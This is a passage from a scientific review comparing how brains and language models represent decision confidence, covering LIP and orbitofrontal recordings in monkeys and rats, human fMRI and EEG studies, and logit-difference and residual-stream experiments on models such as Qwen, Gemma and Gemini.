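Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, found the opposite. They reanalysed eight sessions from two monkeys, in which fine probes recorded 54 to 203 LIP neurons at once. For each session, they trained a decoder to use the neurons' activity from 150 to 50 milliseconds before the eye movement to predict whether the choice was correct. When the monkey chose the target in the neurons' response fields, the decoder separated correct choices from errors with an AUROC of 0.72. It did worse when the monkey chose the other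 target.

The explanation is that neurons with different firing patterns can cancel each other out in the average. For example, suppose one neuron fires at 60 spikes a second before an easy choice and 40 before a hard one, and another does the reverse. Their average is 50 in both cases, but the first neuron's rate minus the second's is +20 before easy choices and −20 before hard ones. In the recordings, some neurons fired more after strong motion and quick decisions, and others fired more after long decisions. On each trial, the average activities of these two groups together predicted accuracy as well as the full set of neurons did. Zylberberg and Shadlen do not think the groups are distinct types of cell, because the neurons' responses vary continuously.

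This complicates the first-order account. The same population of neurons carries information about both choice and accuracy, but a brain area reading it out would have to weight the neurons differently for each. The weighted sum that best predicted the monkey's choice had an AUROC of 0.96 for the choice but only 0.57 for whether it was correct. However, the two kinds of information appeared at about the same time, 0.17 and 0.19 seconds after the motion began, which gives no sign of a separate evaluation that starts later.

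Zylberberg and Shadlen compared the decoded signal with the reports of people who gave their choice and confidence in a single hand movement. The signal and the reported confidence both rose with motion strength on errors as well as on correct trials, so the signal does not produce the folded X that statistical decision confidence predicts in the simplest case. A signal can thus be informative about accuracy and resemble human confidence without showing this pattern.

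These monkeys never reported their confidence or wagered on it, so we don't know whether they used the signal. The signal might also reflect how much reward they expected, because in this task a choice that is more likely to be correct is also more likely to earn juice.

There is also some dispute about what the gradual rise in LIP firing represents. *Evidence or Confidence* suggests that it could represent accumulating confidence instead of raw evidence. LIP neurons fire less before the motion starts when the monkey has four possible answers than when it has two. That makes sense if the signal starts at the probability of guessing correctly, which is 25 percent with four answers and 50 percent with two. A tally of evidence should start at zero in both cases.

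### Suppressing the source of the evidence

Recordings cannot show whether the evidence that drives choices also drives confidence. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) therefore intervened at an earlier stage, the middle temporal area (MT). MT responds to visual motion and supplies evidence for the decision. The researchers used a virus to make MT neurons in two monkeys sensitive to red light, so that the light would suppress them. On half the trials, they aimed a weak laser at a small cluster of neurons that all preferred the same direction of motion.

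If choice and confidence use the same evidence, suppressing neurons that prefer rightward motion should affect both as if the motion were slightly less rightward. This happened on short trials early in a session. Motion strength was measured as the percentage of dots moving together. The strength at which the monkeys chose each direction equally often shifted by 4.7 percentage points, and the strength at which they were most likely to take the sure target shifted by 5.7 points in the same direction.

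The effects disappeared when the dots stayed on for more than about a third of a second. They also faded after about the first 500 trials of a session, even though the light was still suppressing the neurons. Fetsch and colleagues suspect that areas receiving signals from MT came to rely on other sources. The effect on confidence seemed to fade sooner than the effect on choice, but this difference was not statistically significant.

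The matching shifts are good evidence that choice and confidence share a source of evidence, but they do not show whether the brain then uses one internal variable or two. Fleming and Daw's second-order account has two variables, but both respond to the same stimulus, so suppressing the neurons that detect it should shift both.

### Four tests for the logit difference

When a language model answers a two-option question, the obvious candidate for a decision variable is the logit difference between the options, whose sign shows which answer the model favours. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the size of this difference also behaves as the theory of decision confidence predicts.

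They used four models that accept images as well as text. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Google's Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 12B answered immediately. Google's Gemini Flash 3 reasons in writing before it answers. Its logits become extreme once it has stated an answer, so the team cut off its reasoning at 90 percent of its length and asked for the answer then. This did not significantly change its accuracy.

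The model performed three visual tasks. In the first, it picked which of two side-by-side patches of random visual noise had the higher contrast. In the second, it compared the sizes of two circles, one above the other. In the third, it classified a square with rounded corners as more angular or more round. The team could adjust the strength of the evidence in each task, for example by changing the difference in contrast.

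The theory depends on noise in the internal response, but a language model has none, because the same image always produces the same logits. Kumaran and colleagues therefore used variation between images in place of variation between trials. They made many images of each strength, drawing new noise for the contrast patches each time and moving the circles by a few pixels. These changes affected the logit difference without changing the correct answer. The moving-dots task also generates new dots on most trials, but the monkeys' behaviour, unlike the models' logits, varied usefully even when the dots were identical.

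In their tests, Kumaran and colleagues kept two of the four signatures of Hangya and colleagues. Confidence should still predict accuracy among stimuli of equal strength, and it should still show the folded X. They replaced the other two signatures with more basic checks that the model's choices and its logit difference both follow the strength and direction of the evidence.

Qwen passed the basic checks on all three visual tasks, despite some bias. When the circles were the same size, it answered "below" on only about 12.5 percent of trials. The size of its logit difference also predicted accuracy better than the difficulty of the image did. On the contrast task, the AUROC for predicting whether Qwen was right was 0.864 using stimulus strength alone, 0.907 using the logit difference alone, and 0.926 using both.

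Qwen's logit differences also showed the folded X. On contrast trials, their average size rose with the contrast difference when Qwen was right (slope +8.08) and fell when it was wrong (slope −1.11). Increasing the contrast difference by 0.2 therefore raised the average size by about 1.6 on correct trials and lowered it by about 0.2 on errors. The table gives slopes for this and other tasks. The scales differ between models and tasks, so the signs of the slopes matter more than their sizes.

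| Model | Task | Slope on correct trials | Slope on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Contrast | +8.08 | −1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Size | +7.21 | −3.70 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Contrast | +48.7 | about 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Shape | +58.8 | −34.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Contrast | +58.5 | −12.8 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | Contrast | +13.8 | −19.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | City populations | +0.30 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 3 12B | City populations | +0.68 | −0.59 |
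| Qwen 2.5 7B | Blurred scenes, counting | +0.35 | +0.06 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Blurred scenes, existence | +1.22 | +0.02 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | Blurred scenes, counting | +1.18 | −0.09 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | Blurred scenes, existence | +0.62 | +0.14 |

Gemma 3 on contrast was the only exception in the visual tasks. Its logit difference did not fall on errors, but it still predicted accuracy among images of similar strength. The team left out Gemma 4's results on circle size because its accuracy there was close to chance.

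### From memory to complex scenes

Kumaran and colleagues also asked Qwen and Gemma 3 which of two cities has the larger population, much as Sanders and colleagues had asked people about countries. They used the ratio of the two populations to measure the strength of the evidence. This ratio was a poor measure of what the models knew, and Qwen was right only 62 percent of the time and Gemma 3 only 61 percent. Even so, the logit difference passed all four tests, including the folded X.

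The logit difference passed the tests but was not a useful measure of confidence here. Its AUROC was 0.59 for both models, not far above chance. With tens of thousands of questions, even a weak relation produces clear slopes. The tests therefore help identify what kind of signal the logit difference is, but someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer would learn little from it.

The folded X disappeared on harder visual questions from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes containing simple objects of various colours and materials. The models saw images blurred to different degrees and had to say whether two groups of objects were equal in number, or whether a certain object was present. Adding the logit difference to the amount of blur still improved predictions of accuracy, raising AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07. The logit difference rose on correct trials as the images became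 sharper, while on errors it was nearly flat or rose slightly. Kumaran and colleagues write that the slope on errors was never negative, but they report a slope of −0.09 for Gemini on counting, which is close to flat.

They argue that this does not count against the theory. More contrast on the right favours the answer "right", but blur removes information without favouring either answer, so the first two tests don't apply. The theory also makes no firm prediction about errors, because nobody knows how blur changes the model's internal evidence. Their argument is reasonable, and the parietal signal of Zylberberg and Shadlen also lacks a folded X. But it means that finding the pattern supports the theory, while failing to find it does not count against it. The theory will be testable on complex questions only when someone can specify how a model gathers evidence for them.

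Part of the remaining Qwen result is also weaker than it looks. Qwen was so inclined to answer "yes" that the team analysed only questions whose correct answer was yes, so every "yes" was correct and every "no" was an error. Suppose an image is so blurred that Qwen can see nothing in it, and its logit difference ranges from −1 to +3 because of this inclination alone. The "yes" answers would have larger differences on average than the "no" answers, so the logit difference would seem to predict accuracy even though it contained no information about the scene. Gemini did not have this bias, and the team used both yes and no questions for it, so its results are more convincing.

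### Good ranking, wrong threshold

To test whether the logit difference relates to behaviour, Kumaran and colleagues gave Qwen a chance to withhold its answers on the contrast task. They showed it the image, the question and its answer again, and asked whether to give that answer to the user. They instructed it to abstain if it did not think the answer had at least a 60 percent chance of being correct, although abstaining would disappoint the user.

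Qwen had answered 92.2 percent of the questions correctly, but it withheld 87.7 percent of its answers. The answers it gave were right 99.95 percent of the time, and the ones it withheld were right 91.2 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, it would therefore withhold about 800 right ones and 77 wrong ones.

Qwen withheld far more answers than the prompt called for. If a model's confidence matched its accuracy and it withheld only answers below 60 percent, at least 40 percent of the withheld answers would be wrong. Qwen made only 78 errors per 1,000 answers, so a model like this with the same error rate could withhold at most 195 per 1,000 (78 / 0.4). Qwen withheld more than four times as many.

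The model was much better at ranking its answers than at setting a threshold for withholding them. The logit difference predicted which answers it would withhold with an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.796 for stimulus strength. Combining the two raised the AUROC only to 0.843. The answers the model gave had large logit differences and were almost never wrong.

Kumaran and colleagues call the policy near-optimal, partly because it agreed on 91.6 percent of trials with a rule that withholds the same number of answers, starting with the smallest logit differences. That figure overstates how good the policy is, because two unrelated policies that each withheld 87.7 percent of answers would agree on 78 percent of trials by chance (0.877² + 0.123²). The ideal rule would have raised the accuracy of the given answers by only 0.05 percentage points, but this is also weak evidence because there was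 no room to raise it further.

The threshold probably depended on the wording. The team chose 60 percent after finding that looser prompts led Qwen to give nearly every answer and stricter ones led it to withhold nearly every answer. This was sensible for an experiment that needed both kinds of response, but it suggests that the number in the prompt did not work as a probability. The experiment also does not establish that the logit difference causes abstention. The earlier study by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues investigated that question by steering a model.

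### How far the parallel goes

In both LIP neurons and language models, a signal that reflects the choice also helps predict whether the choice is correct, even after accounting for the difficulty of the stimulus. This supports using the logit difference as a measure of a model's confidence in simple choices. It also gives researchers a reason to apply other tests from neuroscience to models.

Both signals also depend on how the answer is given. A logit belongs to a particular token, and the LIP neurons in these experiments represent an eye movement to a particular place. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) trained monkeys to signal that they had reached a decision with one eye movement and to report the decision with a later one. They found that the parietal representation separated into distinct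 but coordinated parts. LIP activity in the usual task may therefore be a special case of how the brain makes decisions, and a model's logits for two letters may likewise be a special case of how the model chooses answers.

The parallel does not show that brains and language models compute confidence in the same way, because many systems that compare a noisy quantity with a boundary would pass the same tests. Webb and colleagues, for instance, trained an artificial neural network on a perceptual task with an opt-out, and it learned to use the same decision variable for choice and confidence, much as LIP neurons seem to. Kumaran and colleagues accept this limit and claim only that the logit difference has the same function as a decision variable.

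The mechanisms clearly differ in some ways. LIP activity builds up over hundreds of milliseconds, and the time it takes affects how strongly a given level of evidence supports a choice. Qwen and the Gemma models produced each answer in one pass through a fixed number of layers, so they had no comparable period of deliberation. Gemini's written reasoning might be closer, but the team measured its logits at only one point. The logit difference is also a single number, whereas a population of neurons can hold accuracy information that is lost when its activity is averaged. The residual stream is a better counterpart to such a population, but this study did not examine it.

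It is also unclear whether the logit difference is a probability or only raw evidence. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that either would pass their tests, because they did not vary the reliability of the evidence independently of its strength. Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen (2016), in *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, had already done this with moving dots. The share of dots moving together stays constant during a trial in the standard display, but in their noisier version it changed randomly with every video frame, around the same average.

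When the motion was noisier, one monkey took the sure target less often and three people gave higher confidence ratings, although accuracy did not improve. The extra noise pushed the accumulated evidence away from zero faster, and both species seem to have treated this as a sign of stronger motion. A model with one fixed rule for converting evidence and time into confidence fit the results much better than a model that adjusted the rule to the noise on each trial. In the wagering model with incomplete knowledge, such results occur because the observer keeps using the noise level it learned in training. The monkey had completed more than 100,000 trials with the standard dots before this experiment. Zylberberg and colleagues do not expect observers to fail to adjust for noise in general, and Adler and Ma found that people take the reliability of the evidence into account in other tasks.

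A researcher could run the same experiment on a language model by degrading the contrast patches by different amounts and comparing answers with equal logit differences. If the logit difference behaves as a probability, those answers should be equally accurate however degraded the images are. If it behaves as raw evidence, answers about the more degraded images should be wrong more often.

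## The signal that judges the choice afterwards: orbitofrontal neurons and the post-answer state

LIP firing and the logit difference are both part of the process that produces the choice. A second-order account also requires a separate evaluation of that choice. In the brain, the best-known candidate is in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes, which neuroscientists had studied mainly for its role in reward. In a language model, the candidate is the post-answer state, the residual-stream vector at the first token after the answer.

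### Orbitofrontal firing between choice and reward

In 2008, Kepecs, Mainen and colleagues published recordings from rats that had learned to sort smells. Each smell was a mixture of two chemicals, and the rat earned a small reward for indicating which was stronger (Medical Xpress, 2008). The closer the mixture was to equal, the harder it was to judge. The reward depended only on whether the rat was right, so its uncertainty about the reward could come only from uncertainty about its own judgement.

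After choosing, the rat had to wait to find out whether it had earned the reward. Mainen and Kepecs (2009), in *Neural representation of behavioral outcomes in the orbitofrontal cortex*, report that one third of the orbitofrontal neurons fired during this wait in the way that models of decision confidence predict. Some of these neurons fired more when the decision was uncertain, and others fired less. Those that fired less showed the folded X pattern. As the mixtures got easier, they fired more after correct choices and less after errors. The other neurons showed the opposite pattern.

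The neurons fired differently after correct choices and errors about the same mixture, which helps rule out the simpler explanation that the rats had learned how often each mixture led to a reward. If a rat has learned that it is rewarded 60 percent of the time on a nearly even mixture and 95 percent of the time on a lopsided one, neurons carrying this expectation should fire equally after right and wrong choices about the same mixture, because the rat has not yet seen the outcome. Mainen and Kepecs conclude that the signal came from the evidence behind the current decision rather than from learning about past rewards.

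Adler and Ma showed that the folded X is weak evidence that the neurons represent a probability. A genuine confidence signal can also lack this pattern. *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence* (Rausch and Zehetleitner, 2019) shows that the pattern disappears when the observer has enough information about how easy each stimulus is. That could be one reason the rats' waiting times in *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* did not show it.

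In *Behavior- And Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Masset, Ott and colleagues (2020) argue that a neural representation of confidence should come from a statistical computation and predict behaviour that depends on confidence. To support metacognition, it should also be abstract, meaning that it appears whatever the source of the evidence and informs several kinds of behaviour.

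In their experiments, rats made some choices by smell and others by sound, and single orbitofrontal neurons encoded confidence in both. The neurons' firing also predicted how long a rat would wait for its reward on that trial and how it would adjust its choices on later trials. Other experiments suggest that the region contributes to such behaviour. Medical Xpress (2014) reports that when researchers inactivated it, rats chose as accurately as before, but their confidence no longer guided how long they waited.

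The orbitofrontal signal is more general than the one in LIP, where neurons represent a plan to look at a particular place. But being in a separate area from the decision does not make the signal second-order in Fleming and Daw's sense, which requires confidence to be based on information or noise that does not also affect the choice. The orbitofrontal cortex might receive a copy of the decision variable and convert it into a common scale for smells and sounds. Mainen and Kepecs note that confidence is already simple to compute in standard models of the decision.

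### Confidence or expected reward

Masset and colleagues' results also leave room for an objection about reward. When every correct choice earns the same reward,

expected reward = P(correct) × size of reward

and the size is constant, so a neuron that represents one side of the equation will seem to represent the other. The objection is especially serious for orbitofrontal neurons. Mainen and Kepecs describe an experiment in which monkeys chose between different kinds and amounts of juice, and some of these neurons fired in line with the monkeys' preferences. They treat confidence as one of several ways in which the region predicts outcomes, and in 2009 they did not know whether the neurons that follow confidence also follow other parts of expected reward.

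Experiments that vary several parts of expected reward have given mixed results on whether single orbitofrontal neurons combine them. In one that Mainen and Kepecs review, single neurons in rats tracked either the size of a reward or the delay before it, but not the two combined. In another, some monkey neurons tracked only one of amount, cost and probability, while others tracked two or all three. So some orbitofrontal neurons combine the parts of value, and a neuron that tracks confidence could be one of them.

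In Medical Xpress' *Key mystery about how the brain produces cognition is finally understood* (2019), Kepecs asks, "How do I really know that this is confidence or this is value?" He used a mathematical model of choice to work out how a confidence signal should vary with the decision's difficulty and the choice made, then looked for neurons that matched. When rats performed a task that combined perceptual decisions with decisions about value, their orbitofrontal neurons fell into distinct groups, each tracking a single quantity, one of which was confidence. Neurons that send signals to the striatum, a deeper region involved in choosing actions, instead carried a combined value. On this evidence, the objection applies to only some orbitofrontal neurons.

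Human experiments can separate confidence from reward by changing the stakes after people make a choice but before they rate their confidence in it. Hoven, Brunner and colleagues (2022) did this with 32 people in *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*. Each person saw two striped patches for 0.15 seconds and chose the one with the higher contrast. About five seconds later, the screen showed whether that choice could win them points, lose them points, or neither, depending on whether it was correct. They then rated their confidence from 50 to 100 percent. Because the stakes appeared after the choice, they could not affect its accuracy.

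The stakes had a small effect on confidence ratings, which rose by about 0.8 percentage points from loss trials to neutral trials, and by the same amount from neutral trials to those with points to win. The ratings separated right from wrong choices about equally well in all three conditions.

Hoven and colleagues used fMRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, and focused on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that overlaps with the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex. While people were choosing, activity there rose with an estimate of their certainty. Once the stakes appeared, activity followed the stakes closely but confidence only weakly. Expected value, which combines stakes and confidence, seemed to fit the activity best.

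But a signal for expected value should follow confidence equally well whether people can win or lose, and that prediction turned out to be wrong. Suppose a right answer wins 100 points on gain trials, and a wrong one costs 100 points on loss trials. If confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.9, expected value rises by 30 points on both, from 60 to 90 on gain trials and from −40 to −10 on loss trials. On neutral trials, expected value stays at zero, so a signal for expected value should not follow confidence, while a signal for confidence alone still should.

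| At stake | If the signal is confidence | If the signal is expected value | Observed link with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points to win | Rises with confidence | Rises with confidence | Strong |
| Nothing | Rises with confidence | Flat | Disrupted |
| Points to lose | Rises with confidence | Rises with confidence | Disrupted |

Neither explanation fits all three conditions, so Hoven and colleagues rejected the expected-value account that their first analyses had favoured. They concluded that motivational signals, especially the prospect of loss, can disrupt confidence signals in this region. *Metacognition and the effect of incentive motivation in two compulsive disorders* used similar stakes with 101 people, some of whom had a gambling disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Averaged over all the stakes, ventromedial activity still rose with confidence during the rating, so the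 disruption is only partial. During the choice, stronger evidence went with higher activity when people were right and lower activity when they were wrong, which is the folded X pattern again.

An fMRI signal averages over a very large number of neurons. If people have separate groups of neurons for confidence and value, as rats seem to, fMRI would blend their signals, and a change in one could hide the other. The human results therefore do not contradict the recordings from single neurons, but they make it risky to infer confidence from the region's overall activity.

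The results are clearer for a nearby area, the perigenual anterior cingulate cortex. Bang and Fleming (2018), in *Distinct encoding of decision confidence in human medial prefrontal cortex*, separated the two factors that determine confidence in a judgement about moving dots, the reliability of the motion and how far its direction lies from the boundary between the two answers. *Private–public mappings in human prefrontal cortex* summarises the result by saying that the area followed every variable needed for an internal sense of confidence. Its activity followed how well people could be expected to perform, and it also varied with the confidence they reported, both between people and between judgements by the same person. This variation with reported confidence is hard to explain if the area registers only how easy the task is.

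### Whether the evaluation comes after the choice

In the rat experiments, the neurons signalled confidence after the choice, but the brain may start evaluating earlier. *Human VMPFC encodes early signatures of confidence in perceptual decisions* combined EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp, with fMRI, and found a confidence signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex before people gave their response. People may settle on an answer before they press a button, so the signal could still follow an internal decision. But it appeared at or near the time of that decision, which makes it unlikely that the signal comes from a separate evaluation that begins only after the choice is complete.

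To separate the two processes, *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions* gave people more evidence than they needed. Twenty people watched a series of tilted patches, about three a second, and judged which of two overlapping ranges of tilt the patches came from. At first they answered as soon as they felt ready. Later they saw the same series again, sometimes with at least four more patches than they had ever waited for, and had to wait until the end to answer.

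The extra patches did not significantly improve people's accuracy, and activity over the motor cortex suggested that they had already prepared their answer. But they still used the extra patches when rating their confidence. The best-fitting model used the same noisy evidence for choice and confidence, but added more noise to the confidence calculation and let it keep using new evidence after the choice was settled. The model therefore lies between a first-order and a second-order account.

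The EEG recordings in *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions* contained two matching signals. One followed the evidence for the choice and weakened once people had made up their minds. The other kept following the evidence, and its likely sources were in the superior parietal and orbitofrontal cortices. Errors in this second signal matched errors in the model's confidence calculation better than those in its choice calculation, which is good evidence for a signal specific to confidence. The evidence for its source is weaker, because signals from deep in the brain are hard to locate from the scalp.

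### Computed on request or stored in advance

A similar question is when a language model computes the confidence it states. Users usually ask for it after the model has answered, so the model might compute it only when asked. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) calls this the just-in-time hypothesis and contrasts it with cached retrieval, in which the model automatically evaluates the answer as soon as it is complete, stores the result, and retrieves it when asked.

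The order of the prompt makes these hypotheses testable. Kumaran and colleagues showed the model a question and its earlier answer, followed by a newline, and only then listed the ten confidence classes and asked for a rating. The model gave its rating after the final "Confidence:". These models attend only to earlier text, so the state at the newline cannot depend on the request that follows. If changing that state changes the rating in a specific way, the information must have been there before the request.

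Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, and trivia questions with short answers. The model got 77.4 percent of the questions right. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, so it distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but imperfectly. Kumaran and colleagues told the model not to reason in writing before giving its rating, which made it easier to trace the information through the network.

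### Changing the post-answer state

First, they steered the model with a vector built by contrasting 25 answers it had rated "Almost certain" with 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector could not simply represent the difference between right and wrong. Adding it to the post-answer state raised the model's stated confidence on other questions, and subtracting it lowered that confidence. The same procedure had no effect at the token right after the newline.

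Steering can mislead if it pushes activations into a state that the model would never normally reach. Kumaran and colleagues report that their interventions stayed within the natural range, but by their own figures the stronger steering did not. They measured how closely the direction of the altered vector matched the original, where 1 is an exact match. The stronger steering gave values of 0.992 and 0.994, below the 0.998 that marked the lower end of natural variation. The weaker steering stayed within the range and still worked. Applying the stronger steering at the next token also left the range but had no effect, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the results.

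The team then ran a patching experiment. They replaced the input vectors for the answer's tokens with averages from other trials, so that the input no longer identified the answer. On questions where the model had been confident, its rating fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at one position and one layer. Restoring the post-answer state recovered 24.3 percent of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4 percent at the next token. For example, if the rating had fallen from 0.85 to 0.05, this recovery would raise it to about 0.24.

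Patching tests whether a state is enough to influence the rating. To test whether the rating depends on the post-answer state, Kumaran and colleagues ablated that state by replacing it with its average over 50 confident and 50 unconfident trials. This partly disrupted the ratings. The result is consistent with the model spreading the information over several layers or having other routes to the same rating.

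The post-answer state might still influence the rating because it contains the answer's content, which the model later uses to compute its confidence. The team tested this by swapping post-answer states between trials with questions and answers of similar length. When a confident trial received the state from an unconfident one, the rating fell, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between trials with similar confidence had much less effect. The original question and answer were still in the model's context, so the swapped state must have carried information about confidence.

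The same interventions also worked at the final colon, but in later layers, as the table shows for Gemma. Cached retrieval predicts this order.

| Intervention | Post-answer state | Next token | Final colon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Strongest at layers 21–25 | No effect | Strongest at layers 30–35 |
| Patching | Partial recovery, peak at layer 25 | No recovery | Near-complete recovery, rising after layer 30 |
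| Ablation | Partial disruption, peak at layer 25 | No effect | Partial disruption, rising after layer 30 |
| Swaps | Rating moves toward the donor's, peak at layer 26 | No effect | Rating moves toward the donor's, in later layers |

The near-complete recovery at the colon is expected because the model produces its rating directly from that position. The earlier, smaller effect at the newline is better evidence of storage.

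### From the answer to the stated number

To trace the route, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions so that information could not pass directly from one to another. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9 and left only a few tokens between the newline and the final colon.

Blocking the newline from attending to the answer changed about 20 percent of the ratings, with the largest effect around layers 22 to 28. Blocking the colon from attending to the newline changed about 21 percent, with the largest effect at layers 30 to 36. When the colon could not attend to the question or the answer, only about 10 percent of the ratings changed, no more than when it could not attend to the token after the newline. Information about confidence therefore seems to pass from the answer's tokens to the newline, then to the final colon, and from there through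 the remaining layers to the stated number.

The route is less direct in the full prompt, which has more than a hundred tokens between the newline and the colon. Blocking attention from the colon to the newline had no effect, but blocking it from every later token changed 20 percent of the ratings, which suggests that the information reaches the colon through the tokens of the request.

Those tokens also weaken the case against computing confidence on request. When no later token could attend to the answer, 70 percent of the ratings changed, and 40 percent still changed when only the newline could. The newline therefore carries much of the information, but later tokens normally attend to the answer directly too. The experiments rule out an evaluation that happens only at the final colon, but they do not rule out that the model does part of the evaluation while it processes the request. Kumaran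 and colleagues call cached retrieval the dominant pathway and allow for others.

### More than token probability

Under a first-order account of stated confidence, the model simply reports how probable its answer tokens were. For each answer, Kumaran and colleagues calculated the mean, minimum, maximum and variance of the tokens' log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave them), and also recorded the values for the first and last tokens. Together, these six measures explained 10 percent of the variance in stated confidence, and the minimum alone explained just as much.

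Adding the post-answer state raised the explained variance by 38 percentage points at layer 40, the best layer. The calculation is

unique R² = R² (state and probabilities together) − R² (probabilities alone)

where R² is the share of variance that a regression explains in trials it was not fitted to. The 38 percent is therefore what the state adds, and the full regression explains about 48 percent.

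Another analysis in the same study gives an R² of about 0.75 for the post-answer state alone, including whatever predictive information it shares with token probabilities. That overlap is too small to reconcile the two figures. If the state alone explains 75 percent of the variance in the rating and the probabilities alone explain 10, adding the state to the probabilities should explain at least 65 more percentage points, not 38.

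Kumaran and colleagues do not explain the gap, but the two regressions used different penalties on large weights. Gemma's residual stream has more than 5,000 dimensions and the regressions were trained on only 3,000 trials, so a weak penalty would let them fit noise and do worse on new trials. This probably explains much of the gap. Both figures are well above 10 percent, but the 0.75 and the 10 percent should not be presented as results of the same analysis.

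The 10 percent figure also needs context because stated confidence depends partly on the prompt. When the model rated the same answers in two runs with differently arranged prompts, the ratings from one run explained only 40 percent of the variance in the other. No measure taken from the first run could therefore be expected to explain all the variance in the second. Token probability is also a rough measure of first-order confidence for free-text answers, because a model can word the same answer in several ways.

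Evidence from just before the answer supports the same conclusion. The model produces its first answer token from the state at the preceding colon. If stated confidence were a readout of the signals that produced the answer, changing this state should change stated confidence. But steering, patching and ablating the state had no effect, and it predicted stated confidence with an R² of only about 0.2. Kumaran and colleagues take this as support for a second-order account, in which the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

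An evaluation that goes beyond token probability is not necessarily more accurate. The 38 percent concerns what the model says about its answers, not whether they are correct. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the 0.71 for stated confidence. Some of what the post-answer state adds could be bias, such as a tendency to give high ratings on familiar topics. A second-order signal in Fleming and Daw's sense should also help a model recognise its own mistakes, and the same group has since studied the post-answer state's role in error detection.

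### Other models and written reasoning

The post-answer state had similar effects in Qwen 2.5 7B, in Gemma with a scale from 0 to 100, and in Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Steering worked less well in Qwen. On the multiple-choice questions, where Gemma gave mostly high ratings, swaps mainly raised low confidence and did little to lower high confidence.

The results were more complicated for Magistral Small, a Mistral model that reasons in writing before it answers. When Kumaran and colleagues disrupted the question, reasoning and answer together, restoring the state at the newline after the answer again brought back much of the lost confidence. Swaps also worked, mostly from low to high, which is unsurprising for a model that rated about 92 percent of its answers "Almost certain".

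But ablating the post-answer state had no effect. Information about the coming rating built up during the written reasoning, and probes could read it about as well at the last reasoning token as at the newline. With the newline's state ablated, the model could presumably still get its confidence from the reasoning. The post-answer state can therefore influence Magistral's rating but is not necessary for it. Magistral is small by current standards, and its reasoning was limited to 1,024 tokens, so models that reason at much greater length may depend even less on a single position.

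### A position in the text and an area of cortex

Orbitofrontal neurons and the post-answer state both carry information about confidence after a choice and before anything external requires it. At that point, the rat has not yet learned whether it will get a reward, and the model has not yet processed the request for a rating. The model's timing is closer to that of rats than to that of people, whose confidence signals can appear before they respond. Even the parallel with rats is inexact, because they expect a possible reward on every trial and so always have a reason to evaluate their choice. The model's prompt also gave a slight hint that an evaluation might follow, because it began by saying that the model would see a question and an answer it had given before.

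The two signals may also be similarly general. Masset and colleagues found that the same orbitofrontal neurons followed confidence in judgements of both smell and sound. Kumaran and colleagues found that the post-answer state influenced ratings for trivia, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, but they ran their experiments separately on each set and did not report whether a steering vector made from trivia questions also raises confidence on mathematics questions.

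The newline is not a counterpart to a brain area. The orbitofrontal cortex is a particular set of cells with its own connections, whereas a language model uses the same weights at every position in the text, and the newline matters only because it comes right after the answer. Kumaran and colleagues compare their result with earlier work on factual recall, in which models gathered facts about a subject at the last token of its name and retrieved them later. The newline may therefore be an ordinary place for storing information about the text before it. A closer counterpart to a brain area would be the attention heads (the separate units within each attention component) that move information about confidence into and out of the newline. Nobody has yet identified the heads that retrieve it.

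The post-answer state also depends only on the text up to that point. As Kumaran and colleagues point out, the model computes the same state whether it has just written an answer or reads the same answer in an otherwise identical prompt. It would therefore evaluate an answer someone else had inserted the same way as its own. If the model picked its answer by a random draw, the only record of the draw is the words it produced. A rat's brain might keep a record of how the decision unfolded, including how long it took and how close the alternative came to being chosen, whereas the model has to work out such things again from the text.

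## How people and models detect their own errors

People often notice a mistake as soon as they make it. In the 1960s, the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt found that people pressing buttons under time pressure could correct most of their errors without feedback. Their corrections came too quickly to be new responses to the stimulus. *Errors and Action Monitoring* (Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq, 2020) describes an experiment in which people took 382 milliseconds on average to respond correctly, but only 179 milliseconds to correct an error after making it. The muscles need about 70 milliseconds to complete a button press, so the correction must have begun about 110 milliseconds after the error.

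### Fast corrections and slower awareness

People sometimes correct errors that they never notice. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, report that some corrections follow the error within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and that people may make them even when told not to. Reporting an error takes longer than correcting it, and a distracting task disrupts reporting more easily.

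Electrodes on the scalp pick up two signals after an error. The error-related negativity (ERN) appears within a tenth of a second and comes mainly from the anterior cingulate cortex. The error positivity (Pe) peaks 200 to 400 milliseconds after the response. In one experiment, people who had to look away from a target corrected every wrong eye movement but noticed only half of them. The ERN was the same size whether or not they noticed the error, while a clear Pe appeared only when they did.

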